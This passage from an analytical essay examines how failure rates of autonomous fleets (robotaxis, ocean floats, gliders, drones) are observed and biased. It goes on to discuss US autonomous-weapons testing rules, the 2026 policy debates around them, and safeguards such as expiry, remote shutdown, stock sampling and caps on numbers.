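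Engineers can improve a fleet even if they never recover its units. The international Argo programme has thousands of floats that drift through the ocean and send measurements by satellite. In 2001 only 20% of one common model could meet the target of four years' service. Brito and colleagues describe two of the faults that institutes and the manufacturer then found. One damaged battery cell could destroy its neighbours, so engineers put a diode between the cells. Sediment could mix with the pump's oil and jam a piston, so they designed a new pump.

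Argo also learned from the floats' technical data that alkaline batteries ran out after about three years, so it looked for alternatives. Lithium batteries have since doubled the battery life of some models to about ten years, although WHOI, an American oceanographic institution that deploys floats, says most still do not last that long. These changes helped only later floats, because those already at sea kept their old batteries and pumps.

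Communication between people mattered as much as data from the floats. In a presentation on improving a European float model, the oceanographer Riser recommended identifying the most common failures, reporting them to the manufacturer, and having successful groups help the others.

### What the operators could see and change

The fleets differ in how easily their operators can notice a failure and do something about it.

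| Fleet | Do operators see failures? | Do units return for repair? | Can operators change the software? | Can they suspend operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Crashes, nearly always; other mistakes, less reliably | Yes, routinely | Yes, across the fleet within a day | Yes, but a stopped car can block a road |
| Predator drones | Yes, though a wreck may be out of reach | After each flight, unless they crash | Yes, on the ground | Yes, by grounding them |
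| Underwater gliders | Usually only when they surface | After weeks or months, unless lost | Partly, by satellite | Only by sending a boat |
| Argo floats | Through satellite data, until they fall silent | Rarely | Some settings, on newer floats | No, but a drifting float does little harm |

Operators sometimes fail to reach a robot even with a satellite link. In early trials described in *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026), only about 89% of attempts to send instructions to a glider succeeded, and the rate was lower in bad weather. The gliders carried plans covering about a day, so they could continue without new ones. *Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2025) notes that poor underwater communication also keeps operators from learning promptly about a vehicle's condition. A robot can therefore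 get into serious trouble before anyone knows.

The ability to see failures seems to matter most, since the other three abilities are of little use to an operator who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Argo improved its floats with good data and almost no repairs. Users of scattered mines and bomblets have none of the four abilities. Even an operator with all four may fail to correct a fault. Waymo had video of its cars, daily access to them, remote updates and the power to stop the service, and its cars still passed stopped school buses after the remedy.

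### Biases in fleet records

Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, according to IIHS, while a robotaxi company has strong legal reasons to report every one, so robotaxis look worse in a simple count. Federal reporting rules also changed in 2025. Before then, if a driverless car scraped its underside while turning into a car park, the scrape counted as a crash in the federal data. The damage threshold is now higher, so reported crashes could fall even if the cars drove as before.

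Failure rates for ocean floats also depend on how failure is defined. Scripps Institution of Oceanography counts a float as failed if any core function has failed, including when its salinity data are bad. It warns against comparing its figures with those of groups that count only floats that have stopped transmitting.

Bad devices and operators also drop out of the record. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. General Motors later closed the robotaxi business. A study of the robotaxis in service in 2026 would therefore leave out Cruise. The study's result could be right for those cars but too optimistic for a new company, which might turn out to be more like Cruise than Waymo.

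Operators can also lower a failure rate by avoiding difficult conditions. If Waymo keeps its cars off freeways and out of heavy rain, they will have fewer failures there, and passengers will be safer. But the lower rate would not be evidence that the software handled floods or roadworks better, and the failures could return when the restrictions end.

A running total can hide a recent decline in safety because it combines many versions of the software. Suppose a new version doubles Waymo's injury crash rate, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, and the fleet drives ten million miles with it. The overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69, which looks like chance. A separate count for the new version would show about 13 injury crashes instead of the seven or so expected with the old one, which should at least prompt an investigation. The fleet would drive those ten million miles in about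 two and a half weeks at its early 2026 pace of four million miles a week.

A growing fleet also stays young. The oldest cars in Waymo's flood recall dated from March 2022, and the company was still adding more. Waymo does not break down its crash figures by the age of the car, so a rise in failures among the oldest cars could be hidden by the many new ones. Euro-Argo, the European part of the float programme, warns of the same problem in its survival figures, because many of its floats are very young and few have stopped working. Waymo's record shows that a fleet can keep a low crash rate while engineers maintain and update it, but the record cannot yet show how a ten-year-old robotaxi will perform.

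## Autonomous weapons: testing rules and the dispute over them

No public record tracks how often weapons that use software to select their targets fail over long service. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, uses evidence from driverless cars because armies do not openly share the problems they have with AI in battle. The dispute over these weapons therefore relies on testing rules, expert argument and comparisons with other devices.

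### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers both kinds but excludes mines, unguided munitions and unexploded ordnance, so it would not apply to Gator mines or M85 bomblets.

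The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" from the 2012 original, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, but they must still be tested.

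The table compares the directive's requirements with the five sources of the gap between tests and service.

| Source of the gap | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Too little testing | Enough testing for "sufficient confidence" in the weapon | The failure rate, confidence level and number of trials |
| Unrepresentative conditions | Realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts | Which climates, terrain and countermeasures to include |
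| Physical ageing | A general principle that testing of AI continues throughout its life | Any schedule for testing old stock |
| Obsolete software | New tests after changes, and the ability to reprogram quickly | Faults that appear although nobody has changed the code |
| Changed surroundings | Monitoring of the environment, the data inputs and how people use the weapon | How to detect errors that nobody sees |

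The directive's phrase "sufficient confidence" does not specify how many trials a weapon needs, so one official could accept 300 clean trials and another could insist on 30,000. The directive makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for work on minimum reliability thresholds but contains none. It also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is a fair principle for a weapon, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide what is acceptable.

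The limits on time and area apply to each attack. A weapon must finish within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. This greatly reduces exposure while the weapon is active, but it doesn't limit how long the weapon can be stored. A missile could spend 20 years in a depot and then comply with a ten-minute limit, even if its parts had decayed and its target-recognition model was 20 years out of date.

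The rules on changes are stricter. After a weapon's first operational test, any change to it requires further tests of whether its critical safety features still work. The weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ substantially from those officials approved. This fits the statistical theory, in which evidence for an old version or place counts only partly towards a new one. But somebody has to recognise that a change has occurred, and an enemy will introduce a new kind of jamming without warning.

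The directive therefore requires a monitoring regime before a weapon enters service. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI weapons and tools. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This suggests that plans for monitoring were not yet routine. It does not show that anyone broke the directive, because some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

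In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. A separate rule still requires testing, but the waiver removes senior officials' check that the tests and the monitoring regime exist. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that requires the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers. Notice would help overseers count the waivers but would not replace the review.

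### Developmental and operational tests

The directive requires two kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers try a weapon under controlled conditions, usually while they are still changing it, to find faults and check it against its specification. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use a nearly finished weapon in conditions meant to resemble war, to see whether it can do its job.

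The US National Research Council's 2015 report *Reliability Growth* found that many defence systems failed to meet their reliability requirements, and that systems often proved less reliable in operational tests than in developmental tests. In developmental tests, the engineers who designed the equipment know how to handle it, and specialists maintain it. Soldiers in operational tests are more likely to drop it, leave it in the rain or use it in ways the designers had not considered.

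A ground robot that averages 100 hours between failures in developmental tests has about an 82% chance of completing a 20-hour mission. If it averages only 50 hours when soldiers use it, the chance falls to 67%.

Operational testing narrows the gap between test and service by making the conditions more realistic, but the weapons are still new and the test is short compared with their service life. It could show that a bomblet fails in mud, but would not reveal a counter that overflows after 248 days or a detonator that decays after 16 years.

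An independent Pentagon office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reviews operational tests and sets standards for collecting data after weapons enter service. By the end of August 2026, the office had removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon said cuts to the office would save money. Saving money may justify a smaller office, but it hardly explains removing finished reports, which cost almost nothing to leave online.

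Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, objected that the annual reports ensure critical faults are fixed before they hurt or kill service members. Terrill adds that the law requires the Pentagon to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress. The argument for secrecy is reasonable, since a list of a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy, but the office could withhold such details without withdrawing every report. Without the reports, outsiders will find it much harder to compare a weapon's test results with its later performance, as researchers did for the M85.

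### Rewriting the rules and speeding up approval in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. A yearly review could help the rules keep up with the technology, but it could also weaken them each year.

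Critics disagree about how much needs to change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require tests of whether AI is robust and how quickly engineers can reprogram it, but it does not describe how to conduct them. Just Security argues for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite, since people use "autonomous weapon" for several different things. Definitions also matter for failure records, because nobody can compare two armies' failure rates if only one counts a supervised missile-defence gun as autonomous.

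The Pentagon has also tried to stop suppliers from setting their own limits. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

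Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy as well. Bloomberg reviewed targeting guidance from April 2026 that describes future systems in which AI would start an action while a human monitors it (published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The guidance also suggests that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. The Pentagon replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These accounts can both be true, because the Pentagon was describing current practice rather than the possible future covered in the guidance.

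In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using a system, and may give interim approval if tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. The armed services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

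Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, since a drone can kill soldiers while they wait for a defence against it. The limit on repeat reviews also avoids wasted work when nothing relevant has changed. But parts can decay and surroundings can gradually change even if nobody alters the system or its official use. The memo will protect against this only if officials treat ageing and gradual changes in surroundings as material changes.

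Hegseth also set up Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat records would provide the evidence that is now missing, if units record failures as carefully as successes.

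Competitions are a weaker guide to reliability, because the winner may have been lucky. Suppose ten designs each fail 5% of the time and each gets 50 trials. There is about a 55% chance that at least one will have no failures. A buyer who chose that design for its perfect record would still get a weapon that fails one time in 20. A fresh set of trials for the winner would give a fairer estimate of its failure rate.

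National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal for a similar command with its own authority to conduct operational tests. The people responsible for getting autonomous weapons into service quickly would then also judge whether the weapons were ready. An independent office could reduce this conflict of interest by checking their work, but the Pentagon is cutting the one it has.

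### Whether better testing is enough

Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants strict governance and physical testing instead of a ban. Her evidence comes from crashes of driverless cars in California in 2023. In about half of them, the driverless car may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people, 10% came from missed detections and 7% from planning mistakes. Developers had anticipated only the last two kinds, so 83% of the crashes were of kinds that emerged after the cars were on public roads.

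These percentages do not show how often the cars crashed. Cummings compares the 50% hit from behind with about 30% for human drivers, but driverless cars can have a higher share of these crashes and still have fewer of them. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes and are hit from behind in 30, while driverless cars have 40 crashes and are hit from behind in 20. The driverless cars' share is higher, but they are hit from behind a third less often. Her finding about what developers failed to anticipate does not depend on this comparison, and that finding is a good reason to distrust a weapon tested only in simulation.

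Her case against putting generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, into weapons has held up less well because it relies partly on tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Those tests are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer models would still need to be tested in the particular weapon and the conditions in which it would be used.

Cummings opposes a ban mainly because the same AI can serve in a weapon, a household device or an airliner's route planner. She therefore proposes physical test ranges and shared international testing protocols. This overlap does make a ban difficult, but a treaty can ban a use without banning the technology behind it. The treaty on cluster munitions, for example, did not ban explosives or artillery. A ban on some autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than that one, since a software update might make a remotely controlled drone autonomous.

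In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the think tank Center for a New American Security, emphasised the size of a failure as well as its probability. He defined a system's damage potential as the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a human can correct it. This depends on the task, the surroundings and how quickly someone can step in. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each attack, so its operator can stop after one mistake. A fully autonomous one might continue until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type might fail in the same way at the same time.

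A more reliable weapon can be more dangerous when danger is measured by the number of mistaken shots. Suppose a supervised weapon fails once in 1,000 missions and its operator always stops it after one mistaken shot, while an unsupervised weapon fails once in 10,000 missions but fires 20 mistaken shots each time. Over 10,000 missions, the supervised weapon would fire about ten mistaken shots and the unsupervised one about 20.

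Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may outperform people in normal conditions, and that humans also make mistakes and commit atrocities in war. He prefers to combine human and machine judgement where possible. His argument depends on whether the human can help, which is doubtful when weapons act too fast for anyone to follow. An operator supervising many weapons could also fall behind when they all need attention at once, as Waymo's remote workers did during the San Francisco power cut.

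The directive treats reliability as depending on the weapon, its task and its users together. Its definition of failure covers failures caused by human error, poor communication between person and machine, enemy decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield, as well as by broken parts and bad code. On this view, a new crew or a new kind of mission can change a weapon's failure rate as much as a new sensor can.

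This seems right, and Patriot's failure at Dhahran is a good example, since the same software caused no serious trouble when crews restarted it often. Cummings similarly argues that driverless cars are really human-assisted, because remote workers help them. She goes too far in concluding that any claim of better-than-human driving is false, because Waymo's low crash rate is still a real result for its cars and staff together. But a buyer could learn little from that rate about the same software in a weapon that had lost contact with its operators. Manufacturers can also use the broad definition to blame soldiers for a bad design.

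Humanitarian groups doubt that testing can solve the problem. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The organisation also opposes cluster munitions. King and colleagues argued that no treaty on those munitions could work if it was based on a maximum failure rate. The same argument would apply to a rule allowing an autonomous weapon that attacked the wrong target in fewer than, say, 1% of tests. The rate could be higher in a real war, and even if it were 1%, 100,000 attacks would include 1,000 on the wrong target.

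The comparison between duds and autonomous weapons has limits. A dud usually harms people because it stays behind, whereas an autonomous weapon can harm them by attacking the wrong target at the intended time. An operator may also be able to update or recall an autonomous weapon. People who object on ethical grounds to machines deciding whom to kill would still object if the machines never failed.

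The military argument is that precise weapons with short active lives could cause less harm in total, even if each one fails more often. For example, an attack might take either 20 cluster shells, each with 88 bomblets, or two guided weapons. At a 2.35% failure rate, the shells would leave about 41 duds. The guided weapons would leave an average of 0.1, even at a 5% failure rate. A drone that searches for an hour is also active for only about one 44,000th as long as a mine that waits five years.

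Scharre cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2015 that a ban was premature because robots might reduce civilian casualties. Robots might do so if they replaced something worse and recognised their targets correctly. When real targets are rare, however, most alarms may be false, and even a precise weapon will then hit the wrong object. Armies might also attack more often if attacks became cheaper and safer for their own soldiers. Arkin's argument is therefore strongest for a short attack on a distinctive military target far from civilians, and weakest for a long search over a town.

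### How five safeguards work and fail

**Fixed expiry** limits how long a weapon is active and retires it before its parts, software and training data become too old. Suppose all but one in 100 of the 10,000 imagined devices switch themselves off after 30 days. At a constant hazard, the devices would produce about three wrongful activations in the first month, and those still active would produce about two more over the rest of the five years, compared with 181 in total without an expiry date. If the hazard rises with age (k = 2), the total would be about 70 instead of about 6,700.

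The gain is smaller if the army keeps replacing the expired devices. At a constant hazard, deploying 10,000 new devices every month for five years would produce about 183 wrongful activations, because the number of device-days would be unchanged. Each batch would also leave about 100 devices that failed to switch off.

An expiry mechanism can fail with the rest of the device if they share a part. The M85's backup, for example, depended on the same detonator as its main fuze. A safer design would disarm when it lost power and use a timer that a wrong date cannot set back. For weapons in storage, the expiry date may be only a written limit that nothing in the weapon enforces, and an army short of ammunition has a strong reason to extend it.

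Remote shutdown helps when surroundings change, software becomes obsolete or devices share a fault, because an operator can stop the whole fleet before understanding the cause. The directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon, but these fail if the command never arrives. Repeating the command makes it more likely to arrive, unless the receiver is broken. If 89% of messages get through, as in the early glider trials, and each attempt is independent, three attempts will fail to reach only about one device in 750.

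An enemy could jam the stop command, or forge it to disable the fleet. Designers could instead make each weapon stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue, so a broken receiver would also stop it. But an enemy could then stop every weapon by jamming the signal, so an army might reject this design. Neither design helps if the operators do not notice that anything is wrong.

Recovering devices and recording their positions reduces the danger after use more than it reduces the failure rate. These measures would also help make up for too little testing, because investigators would have the count of devices they lacked in Lebanon and Kuwait, and engineers could learn from recovered devices what to correct.

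Position records are only as accurate as the device's navigation. If the recorded position is within 50 metres of the true one, a team has to search about 0.8 hectares. If jamming increases the error to a kilometre, the area is 400 times larger. The army may also keep the records secret, or lose access to the ground where the devices fell.

Failure rates calculated from recovered devices can be misleading too, because the devices that fail are often the hardest to find. Suppose 50 of 1,000 devices fail, and the army recovers 95% of the working ones but only 40% of the failed ones. About 2.2% of the recovered devices will have failed, less than half the true rate of 5%. Counting every missing device as a possible failure would at least show how high the rate could be.

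Sampling fielded stock is the most direct check on ageing. Each year the army would take some weapons from depots or the field and test them, including their software and sensors. If it tests 50 and none fail, it can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Combining five years of such samples would lower that limit to about 1.2%, but this assumes that the failure rate stayed the same, which is what the sampling was meant to check.

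Small samples can still give a useful warning. Suppose the army investigates whenever two or more of the 50 weapons fail. If the true failure rate has risen from 1% to 5%, this year's sample has about a 72% chance of triggering an investigation. If the rate is still 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 9%. Stock checks can also keep bad weapons out of use, as when the U.S. Army suspended one lot of ADAM mines after a failed test.

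Sampling can fail if the army draws only from a cool, dry depot while other weapons sit in vehicles in the desert. The army can also repeat the original mistake by firing old weapons on the same hard, flat range. It should therefore include the oldest and worst-stored weapons in each sample and test them in the conditions in which it now expects to fight.

**Caps on numbers** limit exposure and the damage from a fault that every copy shares, but they do not change the failure rate. If the army can have only 1,000 weapons in service at once, at most 1,000 can fail on the same day, and total use cannot exceed 365,000 device-days a year, however often the army replaces them.

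The same cap would do much less to limit duds from weapons that work only once. If the army used all 1,000 every week and replaced them, it would use 52,000 in a year, and a 1% failure rate would leave 520 duds. A rule for these weapons would have to limit how many the army uses rather than how many it has in service. Such limits are difficult to enforce, because outsiders cannot easily count weapons or tell which drones have software that lets them attack without an operator. A cap also makes rare faults take longer to find, because a small fleet produces evidence more slowly.
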